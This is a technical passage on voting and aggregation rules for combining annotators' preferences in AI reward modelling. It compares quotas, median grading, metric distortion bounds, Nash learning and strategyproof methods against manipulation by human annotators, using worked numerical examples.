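Rules outside the compromise family can also fail the equal-loss test. Every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner fails in the 51–49 example, where A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count fails in the 99–1 example, where it selects A although B would spread the losses more evenly. A University of Graz research summary reports mixed results for the Borda count on a related measure, how equally satisfaction is spread among voters. With three voters, the Borda winner consistently spreads satisfaction more equally than the plurality winner, provided the plurality winner is clear. With four or more candidates, the plurality winner sometimes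 spreads it more equally.

Equal loss also has serious drawbacks. In the 99–1 example it selects B, so 99 annotators each lose one place so that one annotator can gain two. It is therefore as vulnerable to a single mistaken label there as Fallback Bargaining is.

It can also select a response that leaves the annotators worse off overall. Suppose one annotator ranks eight responses X, P, Q, R, Y, S, T, U and another ranks them S, T, Y, X, P, Q, R, U. The table shows four of the responses.

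| Response | First annotator's rank | Second annotator's rank | Difference | Total places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| S | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| U | 8 | 8 | 0 | 14 |

U gives both annotators the same loss, but both rank it last, so the further condition excludes it. The same condition excludes P, Q and R, because both annotators prefer X to them, and T, because both prefer S to it. Of the three responses that remain, Y has the most equal losses, but Fallback Bargaining selects X. The annotators lose half as many places in total with X as with Y, and X is the only response in the upper half of both rankings. Choosing Y instead of X would move the first annotator from their first choice to their fifth, and the second would gain one place.

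*Two principles for two-person social choice* (2025) proves that this conflict is general. No rule can both satisfy minimal dispersion, a version of equal loss, and always choose from the upper half of both people's rankings. Some rules avoid the conflict by applying minimal dispersion only to alternatives in both upper halves, which here would lead back to X. Equal loss also assumes that losing a place harms every annotator equally, and rankings provide no evidence of that.

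### Counting groups instead of annotators

All of these methods count individuals. If a developer wants to protect particular stakeholders, such as patients or speakers of a minority language, giving each group a vote may seem more direct.

Suppose a hospital asks 60 patients, 25 nurses and 15 pharmacists to rank three answers to a question about a drug's side effects. All the patients rank them A, B, C, and all the staff rank them B, C, A. If each annotator has one vote and the rule uses a majority quota, A wins with 60 of the 100 first places. If each of the three groups has one vote, B wins with the support of the nurses and the pharmacists. If each group's vote is weighted by its size, A wins again.

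In this case, counting groups selects the response that everyone ranks in their top two, but it doesn't do so reliably. If the staff had ranked the answers C, B, A, the group vote would have selected C, which all 60 patients ranked last. Counting groups can therefore leave the largest group as completely outvoted as the smaller groups would otherwise have been.

Group votes also hide disagreement within each group. Suppose only 13 of the 25 nurses and 8 of the 15 pharmacists rank the answers B, C, A, and the remaining staff agree with the patients. B still wins by two groups to one, although 79 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B.

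Felsenthal and Machover (1999), in *Minimizing the mean majority deficit*, study the same problem in councils where each member votes yes or no, following the majority in their district. They define the majority deficit as the size of the majority among all citizens minus the number of citizens who agree with the council's decision. If we treat the choice between A and B as a yes-or-no vote, the hospital's deficit is 79 − 21 = 58.

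The average size of this deficit depends on the size of the groups. In *Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems*, Beisbart and Bovens (2013) find that if an odd number of people are divided into groups of equal size, the average deficit is greatest when group size is close to the square root of the population. For 121 annotators, that means 11 groups of 11, which could easily look like a sensible design. However, the average weights every pattern of votes equally, and a developer would normally form stakeholder groups from people who are expected to agree. If they do agree, the hidden minorities within groups will be smaller.

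Adding more levels of groups can concentrate power further. Suppose 81 annotators vote in groups of three, and the winners of those votes are again grouped in threes until one result remains. Two votes out of three decide each step, so 16 well-placed annotators can determine the outcome, even though every annotator has the same role in the procedure. *Equitable Voting Rules*, by Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, proves more generally that a vanishingly small fraction of voters can win under a rule that gives all voters equal roles.

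The developer also has to decide what counts as a group. If the hospital treated nurses and pharmacists as one group, the groups' first choices would split evenly between A and B. The right division can't be determined from the rankings or the voting rule, so the developer needs to justify the choice of groups on grounds that don't depend on which answer wins.

### Choosing between a majority quota and a higher one

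The first argument for a majority quota is that annotators make mistakes. Suppose all five annotators on a panel like A best, but each has an independent 5% chance of placing it last by mistake. The third column below shows how often such mistakes leave A with too few first places to win at rank 1. The last column assumes that nobody makes mistakes and that 10% of the population rank A last, while everyone else ranks it first. It shows how often a random panel of five includes enough of that minority to stop A from winning at rank 1.

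| Quota on a panel of five | Annotators needed to stop A at rank 1 | How often errors stop A | How often a 10% minority stops A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 23% | 41% |

Larger panels make the problem worse under unanimity. At the same error rate, a panel of 20 would contain at least one mistaken label 64% of the time, and a panel of 100 would almost always contain one. A majority quota becomes more reliable as the panel grows, because the share of mistaken labels stays close to 5%. It also limits the influence of an annotator who has highly unusual preferences or clicks at random.

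Even if every label is accurate, it isn't obvious that one objection should outweigh 99 first choices. High quotas favour whichever response annotators object to least, which in the mortgage example was the hedged recommendation. A developer who applied unanimity to thousands of prompts could end up with a model that hedges even when almost everyone wants a direct answer.

Designers of voting rules may also overvalue the power to block. Rablen (2018) examined how heads of government negotiated the European Union's voting rule in the Treaty of Lisbon and found strong loss aversion, with an estimated coefficient of 4.4, meaning that losses weighed several times as heavily as equal gains. Rablen argues that loss aversion leads designers to create inefficiently large blocking powers at the expense of the power to act. The comparison with reward modelling is imperfect because a blocked proposal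 normally leaves existing law in place, whereas blocking one response usually makes another the winner.

The argument for a high quota is that the same people may otherwise lose repeatedly. If the same 49% of a population hold a distinct view on a whole class of prompts, a majority quota can give them their last choice on every one, and Coyne's argument that people who lose on one issue can win on the next no longer holds. Because the developer trains a single model on all those results, the minority gets no proportional share of the outcome. In the 51–49 example, a quota above 51 would select B, giving 51 annotators a result one place lower in their rankings and the other 49 a result two places higher in theirs.

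A high quota can also be the only way for a small group to affect the result. On a panel of five, a group that makes up a tenth of the population will usually have one member or none. That member may be the only annotator who knows that a response is degrading or dangerous to people like them. With a majority quota, the other four can outvote this objection without considering it. Where annotators give their own views, calling the dissenter an outlier assumes that their view should not count, which is the point in dispute.

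A majority quota can also be unstable. If one of the 51 annotators who prefer A switched to the ranking B, C, A, the panel would split evenly, and B would win at rank 2 under a quota of 51. Majority quotas are robust when one side is much larger than the other, but when the sides are close, the outcome can depend on a single label, as it does under unanimity in the 99–1 example.

The last two columns of the table rise together because the rule can't tell a mistaken label from a sincere objection. Changing the quota alone can't reduce the influence of mistakes without also reducing the influence of sincere objections. Before a single label blocks a response, the developer could ask the annotator to confirm it and give a reason. This takes little work compared with collecting a whole new set of rankings, and it would catch an annotator who had read the scale upside down.

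A larger panel also makes intermediate quotas more useful. With 100 annotators and a quota of 90, it takes 11 annotators to block a first choice shared by the rest. If each annotator had an independent 5% chance of error, 11 or more would err only about 1% of the time. A minority that makes up 15% of the population would have at least 11 members on a random panel about 90% of the time. The 1% figure doesn't hold if the errors have a common cause, such as an ambiguous instruction, because many annotators might then make the same mistake and look like a minority with a shared view.

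## What ranks and medians lose about strength of preference

A quota counts how many annotators object to a response, but not how strongly. In the 51–49 example, 51 annotators prefer A to B, and the other 49 rank B first and A last. If the 51 find A and B almost equally good and the 49 think A is dangerous, B is clearly the better choice. If the 51 think B is useless and the 49 would accept any of the three, A is better. The rankings are the same in both situations, so a rule that uses only rankings must choose wrongly in one of them.

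The Borda count assumes that every step in a ranking reflects the same strength of preference, rather than measuring that strength. Majority Judgement collects grades, which can record strength, but it compares responses by their median grades and mostly ignores how far the other grades lie from the median.

### What the median ignores

Five annotators grade two responses from 0 to 5.

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median | Mean |
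|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | **4** | 2.4 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | **3.8** |

Three annotators prefer X by one grade, giving X a 4 and Y a 3, and two prefer Y by five grades. Majority Judgement compares medians and selects X, while a rule that compares means selects Y. The two who prefer Y can't change either median, whatever grades they give, because the other three are a majority and gave identical grades.

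In the next example, the median also goes against the majority.

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | **3** | 2.4 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | **3.0** |

Four of the five annotators grade Y higher, but X has the higher median. Every annotator grades the two responses exactly one grade apart, so Y should win whether we count annotators or add up the strengths of their preferences. X wins because the method takes the median of each response's grades separately, ignoring which annotator gave which grade.

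Even on a large panel, the response with the higher median grade can be the one that almost every annotator likes less. Suppose 1,000 annotators give X a 0 and Y a 1, another 1,000 give X a 4 and Y a 5, and one gives X a 3 and Y a 2. X wins by a median of 3 to 2, although 2,000 of the 2,001 annotators prefer Y. The Majoritarian Compromise would select Y if it were applied to the same annotators' rankings.

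Raising the quota to four of the five annotators changes both results. A response's score is then its second-lowest grade, which at least four annotators met or exceeded, and Y wins the first example by 3 to 0 and the second by 2 to 1. But this score also depends on only one position in the sorted grades, so Y would still score 3 in the first example if annotators 4 and 5 had graded it 3 instead of 5.

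### The dispute over Majority Judgement

Balinski and Laraki defend the median partly because it resists exaggeration. In the first example, the last two annotators might really think that X deserves a 3 and Y a 4. X would then have the higher mean, 3.6 to 3.4. If these annotators report 0 and 5 instead, Y wins on the mean, 3.8 to 2.4, but X's median stays at 4 and Y's at 3. Balinski and Laraki also prove a more general result about how few voters gain from dishonest grades under median rules.

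The drawback of this protection is that a sincere 0 has no more effect than an exaggerated one. If annotators 4 and 5 gave X a 0 because it contains dangerous advice, the median discards the information the developer needed. How useful the protection is therefore depends on how likely annotators are to exaggerate. A paid annotator may have less reason to exaggerate than a voter in an election.

Balinski and Laraki also argue that people can share a language of grades, because words such as "Good" and "Poor" have a common meaning that numbers and ranks lack. They tested the method in an exit poll during the 2007 French presidential election. People who knew French politics always identified the four main candidates from the grades alone. The grades therefore carried information about the candidates, but this doesn't show that any two voters meant the same thing by "Good".

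Critics point out that under a median rule, a sincere ballot can hurt the person who casts it. Suppose four annotators all grade X 3, while two grade Y 1 and two grade Y 4. X's median is 3 and Y's is 1, taking the lower of the two middle grades, so X wins. A fifth annotator then grades X 5 and Y 4. X's median is still 3, but Y's rises to 4, so Y wins. The fifth annotator prefers X and would have got a better result by not voting. This can't happen under a rule that compares means, because the new ballot adds more to X's total than to Y's.

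Compromise rules that use rankings have the same fault. Suppose the quota is three and four annotators rank five responses as follows, from best to worst: YPXQR, YQXPR, PRXQY and QRXPY. No response is in the top two for more than two annotators, but X is in the top three for all four, so X wins. If a fifth annotator submits XYPQR, Y is in the top two for three annotators and wins instead. For a developer, the bigger worry is that one more label in favour of X can make the reward model learn to prefer Y, rather than that annotators will stay away.

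Balinski and Laraki proved that, under a mild continuity condition, only rules that add up points can avoid such failures, but they expect the failures to be rare in practice. That may be reasonable for a large electorate. On a panel of four or five, however, a single ballot can move the median a long way. They have a better reply to the related complaint that a response can win in two batches of labels but lose when a developer pools them. They argue that if one group grades X Excellent and Y Good, and another grades X Acceptable and Y Poor, the groups do not agree about X, even though both prefer it to Y.

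The economist Jean-François Laslier raised a different objection, that when opinions lie along a line, Majority Judgement tends to favour the more united side over the centre. For example, 650 annotators might form seven groups, ordered from most cautious to most permissive. The three cautious groups have 101 annotators each, the middle group has 50, and the three permissive groups have 99 each. Each group gives its favourite of seven responses the top grade on a seven-grade scale and takes off one grade for each step away from that favourite.

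Five of the responses tie with the same median grade, and the favourite of the second most cautious group wins the tie-break. However, 347 annotators grade the middle group's favourite above this winner, 202 grade it below, and 101 grade the two equally. The middle group's favourite also has a mean nearly half a grade higher. The cautious groups have only six more members in total than the permissive ones, but this is enough for a response well to the cautious side of the centre to win the tie-break.

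### Whether a 4 means the same to everyone

Means and medians both compare grades across annotators, but only the mean assumes that the steps between grades are equal. The result in the first example is not very sensitive to this assumption, because the mean would favour X only if the step from 3 to 4 were worth more than two-thirds of the distance from 0 to 5. The median still requires annotators to mean the same thing by each grade.

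In the second example, the result depends on how strict one annotator is overall. Annotator 3 gives X a 3 and Y a 2. If a stricter person with the same preference had given them a 2 and a 1, both medians would be 2 and the tie-break would select Y.

A developer could correct for such habits by adjusting each annotator's grades based on how they grade other responses. Suppose that, across many prompts, the grades of annotators 4 and 5 in the first example typically vary by 2.5 points, and the other three annotators' grades by 0.5. If the developer divides the strength of each preference by its annotator's typical variation, all five preferences become equally strong, and X wins because three annotators favour it.

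This correction is right if annotators 4 and 5 just like extreme numbers, but wrong if they care more, for example because the prompts are about an illness that only they have. The grades look the same in both cases. Rankings avoid differences in grading habits because no annotator can use a wider or stricter scale than another, but for the same reason no annotator can report a stronger preference.

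### A limit on the total cost

A voting rule that uses only rankings can still limit how bad its result is, given a further assumption about strength of preference. The usual assumption is that annotators and responses are points in a space, and each annotator ranks closer responses higher. The distance between an annotator and a response measures how bad it would be for that annotator if the response won. A rule's metric distortion is the worst-case ratio between the winning response's total distance from all annotators and the smallest such total for any response.

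In the 51–49 example, B and C could be at the same point, with A two units away. The 49 annotators are at B, and the 51 are halfway between A and B, where they are equally far from all three options and so can rank A first. The total distance from the annotators is 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149 for A and 51 for B. The Majoritarian Compromise selects A, whose total distance is 2.92 times the minimum.

No rule that always picks a single response from the rankings can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose two annotators disagree about which of two responses is better. Whichever response the rule selects, its supporter might be halfway between the two while the other annotator is at the rejected response. The selected response's total distance from the two annotators is then three times that of the rejected one. Some rules, including Plurality Veto, do guarantee a ratio of at most 3.

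Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, prove that the Majoritarian Compromise and the Bucklin method have a metric distortion of at most 5, improving on an earlier bound of 11 for the Majoritarian Compromise. The Copeland rule also has a distortion of 5. Elementary scoring rules, which always count to the same rank, have unbounded distortion. For example, if all the annotators are at response B and rank a very distant response A second, a rule that always counts to rank 2 can't separate them, because both are in everyone's top two.

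For a quota equal to a share k of the panel, the bound is the larger of

(2 − k) / k and (3 − k) / (1 − k).

The first expression falls and the second rises as the quota increases. They meet at a quota of about 38.2%, which gives the lowest bound. Frank and Peters show that no better bound is possible for large panels.

| Quota as a share of a large panel | Metric distortion |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7 |
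| 38.2% | 4.24 |
| 50% | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 7 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 90% | 21 |

A four-response version of one of their constructions shows how a majority quota can come close to 5. The distances in the last two columns are consistent with the rankings.

| Annotators | Ranking, best to worst | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | B, A, C, D | 2 | 0 |
| 49 | C, D, B, A | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | A, C, D, B | 1 | 1 |

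With a quota of 51, B has only 50 supporters at rank 1 and gains none at rank 2, where A wins with 51. A wins even though 99 of the 100 annotators prefer B to A, and A's total cost is 248, which is 4.96 times B's total cost of 50. With a quota of 39, B would have won at rank 1.

This supports a quota somewhat below half, but the bound describes only the worst case. In the earlier 100-annotator profile, every quota from 37 to 53 selects the same response, so lowering the quota from 51 to 39 would not change the result.

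High quotas do much worse. With 100 annotators and a quota of 99, the distortion is at least 100. Under Fallback Bargaining, the 99–1 example alone gives a ratio of 199 if the 99 annotators are at A, B and C are both at a single point two units away, and the dissenter is halfway between. A's total distance from the annotators is 1, but the rule selects B, which is 2 units from each of the 99 and 1 from the dissenter. Under Fallback Bargaining, no limit on this ratio holds for panels of every size.

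### How the proof works

Frank and Peters compare the winner, a, with any other response, b, and show that each annotator's cost under a is limited by costs that annotators would have had under b. Suppose annotator i likes a at least as much as some response c, and annotator j likes c at least as much as b. Then i is no further from a than from c. One route from i to c goes through b and j, and its last step, from j to c, is no longer than the distance from j to b. So

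cost of a to i ≤ cost of b to i + 2 × (cost of b to j).

A similar argument limits the cost of a to j by twice i's cost under b plus three times j's own.

The next step is to find enough such pairs of annotators. If a wins at rank r among m responses, at least q annotators have a in their top r. Each of them has at least m − r + 1 responses that they like no better than a, counting a itself. Fewer than q annotators have b in their top r − 1, because otherwise b would have won earlier. Everyone else has at least r responses that they like at least as much as b, counting b itself. For one annotator from each group, the sizes of these two sets add up to at least m + 1. Since there are only m responses, the sets must share at least one, which is the c that connects i and j.

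Finally, a matching theorem shows how to spread the extra costs so that no annotator's cost under b is counted too often in the total. With a majority quota, the total cost of a is then at most five times that of b.

The last step also explains why both very high and very low quotas do badly. With a quota of 99 out of 100, the proof guarantees only two annotators who don't have b in their top r − 1, and those two must offset the extra costs of almost everyone else. With a very low quota, few annotators are certain to support a, and they must offset the costs of all those who don't.

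### What a low total can hide

Limiting the total distance between annotators and the winner doesn't limit the distance for any one group. In the 51–49 example, A's ratio of 2.92 is below the best guarantee that any deterministic rule can offer. But if A wins, the 49 annotators at B are a combined distance of 98 from the winner, compared with zero if B wins.

A response with the lowest possible total distance from the annotators can still be bad for a minority. If 90 annotators are at A and 10 are at B, A has the lowest total however far apart the two responses are. Choosing A therefore gives a perfect ratio of 1, no matter how much the ten lose.

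Treating preferences as distances also rules out some of the cases that matter most. Suppose a response about a common drug omits a warning that only some patients need. The omission could badly harm those patients, while other readers might slightly prefer the shorter response but be happy with either. The distance model doesn't allow this, because if the two responses are far apart, anyone who prefers the shorter one must be at least half that distance from the longer one, and so can't be happy with both.

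Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) criticise distance models for this reason in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, and allow each user to have any value between 0 and 1 for each response. If rankings follow such values exactly, the distortion of the Majoritarian Compromise has no upper limit. For example, each of 100 annotators might get a value of 1 from a different first choice and nothing from any other response. If they all rank the same worthless response second, the rule selects it at rank 2, for a total value of zero.

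### Strength in the frequency of choices

Gölz and colleagues avoid such extreme results by assuming that people's choices are partly random, with each user following their own Bradley–Terry model. How often people choose a response then gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. A parameter β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the higher-valued response 99.3% of the time.

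Comparisons capture strength of preference only partly, because the chance of choosing a response can't rise above 100% however strong the preference is. Gölz and colleagues illustrate the loss with an intense minority. Suppose β is 5 and about 2.5% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Minority users choose A 99.3% of the time, and majority users choose it 48.8% of the time. Overall, A wins exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other response. The data therefore can't distinguish A from the other responses, although its average value is about 2.5 times theirs.

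If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 at β = 5. More data of the same kind don't lower this limit. If users supply several comparisons each, the same limit applies to the Borda count and to every other rule that gives a response losing all its head-to-head contests no more than an equal chance of selection. The Majoritarian Compromise can select such a response, so the proof for several comparisons doesn't cover it.

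An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in pairwise comparisons. Standard reward modelling, which is equivalent to the Borda count in this setting, has a distortion of at most the square of that limit, or 6.42 at β = 5. For large β, its distortion is at least about twice the best possible. When training must also keep the language model close to its starting point, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same.

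These figures are not directly comparable with the 5 that Frank and Peters prove, because they measure lost value when people choose with some randomness, while the 5 measures added distance when rankings are exact. Neither result shows that a reward model trained on compromise winners would serve people better or worse than a standard one.

The guarantee for Nash learning also covers only the average user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested how groups fare, using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They gave each method one simulated comparison per person and measured the results on held-out ratings. Two methods that learned a single mixture for everyone produced a higher average rating than serving the four coffees equally often, but a lower one for several groups. For the worst-off group, the value of the best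 fixed mixture was on average 1.28 times that of Nash learning and 1.12 times that of serving the coffees equally often.

Brodkey and colleagues reduced this ratio to 1.08 with a method that serves different mixtures to different groups. It extends the guarantee Gölz and colleagues proved for Nash learning to every group a developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement and after seeing some of the data, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the general problem. The method also requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, whereas a reward model that gives each response the same score for everyone can't distinguish between groups.

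### Asking how much a difference matters

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that choice frequencies measure strength of preference at all. People would almost always choose a response over an otherwise identical one with an obvious spelling error, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The two frequencies would be nearly the same, but the difference in medical advice matters far more.

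Comparisons alone can't always identify the model a developer would prefer. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a prompt about style. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method that uses only those data must choose the same model for both, and one developer will get the model they like less. Voting separately on each prompt has the same weakness, because a compromise rule doesn't record how important each result is.

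Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. The annotators priced more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. The training method minimises the squared error between the gap in the two responses' scores and the stated amount, so a five-dollar difference should produce five times the score gap of a one-dollar difference. With the Copeland-style loss that An and colleagues propose, by contrast, the benefit of widening a score gap levels off.

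In one test, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In a second test, they trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the real annotations. Training on amounts favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of held-out cases, and training on choices did so in 51.1%. When each case was weighted by the stated amount, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. On differences of style, training on choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. These results would be expected if the amounts directed training towards larger differences, but the gains are modest and come from one small model.

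The amounts are also hypothetical, since nobody paid. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they spend, and divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable. This keeps richer annotators from having more influence simply because they can afford to name larger sums, but it also gives every annotator's amounts the same overall spread, even if one annotator cares more than the others about most of the prompts.

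Whitfill and Slocum treat the labels as evidence of a single developer's preferences, so they don't have to decide how to combine conflicting ones, but a developer with a divided panel would have to. Adding up the amounts annotators would pay lets a few strong preferences outweigh many weak ones, which is useful if the amounts are honest and comparable. Taking the median amount limits the influence of exaggeration, but it can still ignore strong preferences. If each one-grade difference in the two five-annotator examples is worth one dollar, the median annotator would pay a dollar to get X instead of Y in the first example and a dollar to get Y instead of X in the second. Taking the median of each person's difference corrects the second result, where four of five preferred Y, but the two annotators with the strongest preferences in the first example still have no effect.

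## What happens when annotators misreport

Annotators who know roughly how a developer will use their labels can sometimes get a result they prefer by deliberately giving false ones. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worry about people who systematically misstate their preferences so that a model will reinforce narratives they favour. Standard reward modelling is vulnerable to this because an annotator can lower a response's Borda score by labelling it worse than weak responses as well as strong ones. An organised group could do the same across thousands of prompts if enough of its members became annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this depends partly on how a platform contracts its labellers.

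Annotators may also give false labels to save effort. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model effort and truthfulness together, since an annotator paid per comparison may gain by not reading the responses. Such an annotator usually doesn't care which response wins. Most of the results below assume annotators who do care, so these results apply best to volunteers, campaigners and stakeholder panels.

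### One extreme report

Medians, whether of grades or other numbers, resist exaggeration. Suppose five annotators state how much weight a model should give to caution, and answer −1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. If the first annotator reports −20 instead of −1, the mean falls from 1.4 to −2.4, but the median stays at 2.

The annotator who answered 3 wants a result higher than the median of 2, but reporting 30 leaves the median unchanged, and reporting anything below 2 lowers it. If each annotator wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number, none can do better than reporting that number truthfully, whatever the others report.

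Compromise rules lose this protection when there are three or more responses. Because they compare several responses at once, an annotator can help one by misreporting where another ranks.

### Two misreports that work

Suppose five annotators rank three responses. Two rank them A, C, B; two rank them B, A, C; and one ranks them C, B, A. With a quota of three, the Majoritarian Compromise selects A, the fifth annotator's last choice, at rank 2. If that annotator instead submits B, C, A, then B has a majority of first places and wins at rank 1.

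| Response | Honest support at rank 1 | Honest support at rank 2 | Support at rank 1 after the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | **4** | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | **3** |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The fifth annotator has given up on C, which was not going to win, and gets their second choice instead of their last.

Under Fallback Bargaining, an annotator can do even better by falsely ranking the compromise response last. Suppose three of five annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, D, A, C. B wins at rank 2, because everyone has it in their top two. If one of the first three submits A, C, D, B instead, B lacks unanimous support until rank 4, and A, that annotator's first choice, wins at rank 3.

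The veto protects annotators who sincerely object to a response, but it also benefits those who pretend to object. If one of the two annotators who prefer B responds by ranking A last, every response is ranked last by someone, and all four tie. With a quota of four, a single misreport would not have been enough to block B, because B would still have had four supporters at rank 2. Two of the three annotators who prefer A would have had to misreport together.

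In both examples, the annotator needs to know roughly how the others will vote. Someone labelling a single prompt alone seldom knows this, but a group that has seen many results from the same panel might.

### What it costs to rule out manipulation

A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that always picks a single winner, and can pick any of at least three responses, is strategyproof only if it always follows the same annotator. No compromise rule does that, so under each of them some combinations of preferences let an annotator gain by misreporting.

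Kleine Buening and colleagues show that annotators can also manipulate two methods designed to handle differing preferences. Pessimistic Social Welfare aims for the highest average reward, and MaxMin-RLHF aims to help the worst-off annotator. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that a strategic annotator labels as if they had different weights.

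The example for the first method has two annotators and two features, which we can call detail and caution. Response a scores 1/2 on each, while response b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on caution. One annotator values only detail and the other only caution, each with a weight of 1. The total reward is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the method chooses a. If the first annotator pretends to dislike caution, with a weight of −1, the reported total for a falls to 1/2 and the method chooses b. The first annotator's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second annotator's falls from 1/2 to 0.

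An annotator can claim to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, because their preferred response has a lot of it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one annotator doing this can reduce total welfare from near its maximum to almost nothing.

A method that rules out manipulation entirely can also do badly. In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare with k annotators. To see why, suppose each annotator has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them. They all share the same second choice, worth almost 1, and the other responses are worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice has a total value of nearly k. A method that follows one annotator, whether fixed or drawn at random, picks a favourite with a total value of about 1. (The full proof also covers strategyproof methods that only ever choose between two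 fixed responses.)

A compromise rule with any quota above one would find the shared second choice at rank 2. In this case at least, a strategyproof method gives up the ability to find a compromise.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two responses. Compromise rules are then votes between the two, and an annotator never gains by voting for the response they like less. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, extend this to a model that makes many such choices. They prove that voting separately on each pair is strategyproof if annotators' rewards are weighted sums of fixed features and only the direction of each vote counts, not its strength. The same is true of letting a randomly chosen annotator decide.

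They also find that standard RLHF becomes strategyproof when annotators label without random error and each pair of responses is as common in training as in use. This is consistent with the point about Borda scores because the deployed model here only chooses between two offered responses. A language model that writes freely has far more than two options, so an annotator can gain by marking down a rival to the response they prefer.

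Strategyproofness does not guarantee good results. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the welfare loss from following a random annotator has no upper limit, because a small group may strongly prefer one option while the majority weakly prefers another. The loss was limited in their four datasets, one of which covers 2,387 people's choices between language model responses.

### A median of fitted preferences

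Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a four-step method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which is only approximately strategyproof. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the observed labels most probable.

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each annotator's own comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Form a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that the annotator could plausibly have. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, its size shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n).
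3. Pick one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination gives a collection of medians, M.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

If z(π) is the average feature values of the responses that policy π produces, the last step maximises

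min over θ in M of θ · z(π).

Taking the lowest value makes the method pessimistic. A policy can't win just because the labels say too little about its weaknesses.

This rule takes medians of feature weights rather than ranks, so it differs from the Median Voting Rule despite its name. The two can give different results even when the weights are known exactly. The next table uses responses a and b from the earlier example.

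| | Weight on detail | Weight on caution | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | **0.75** |
| Annotator 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | **0.80** | 0.45 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.20 | **0.45** |
| Median weights | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.50** | 0.45 |

Two of the three annotators prefer b, so the Median Voting Rule selects it, but the median weights favour a.

Annotator 1 can also manipulate this result by reporting a weight of 0 on caution. The median weight on caution then falls to 0, the value of a drops to 0.30, and b wins. Under the median, annotator 1 can't raise the combined weight on detail, but lowering the weight on caution has the same effect because choosing between a and b means trading one feature for the other.

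To rule out such trades, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the feature values available to policies fill a hyperrectangle, meaning that every combination of values within the features' limits is achievable. For example, a policy can have the most detail together with any amount of caution. The best policy then takes the highest value of each feature with a positive median weight and the lowest value of each feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each median matters. An annotator whose own weight has the same sign as the median has nothing to gain by misreporting it, and one whose weight has the opposite sign can't change the median's sign by misreporting. The method is therefore fully strategyproof when the weights are known exactly.

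The assumption also explains why the method can avoid the 1/k limit. In the proof of that limit, each response has its own feature, so giving one response more probability means giving the others less, and the available values don't form a box. The values available with real responses probably don't form a box either. For example, more detail usually means more length, and adding a warning can make an answer more cautious but less direct.

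When the developer has to estimate the weights from labels, an annotator may gain a little by misreporting. The gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many labels from that annotator would halve the limit. The limit also depends on how well the labelled pairs cover the features of every policy that a misreport might produce, not just the best policy. Annotators may still exaggerate their true preferences so that estimation error doesn't flip the sign of a weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this doesn't weaken their welfare guarantee.

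That guarantee limits the shortfall from the best average welfare to roughly

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

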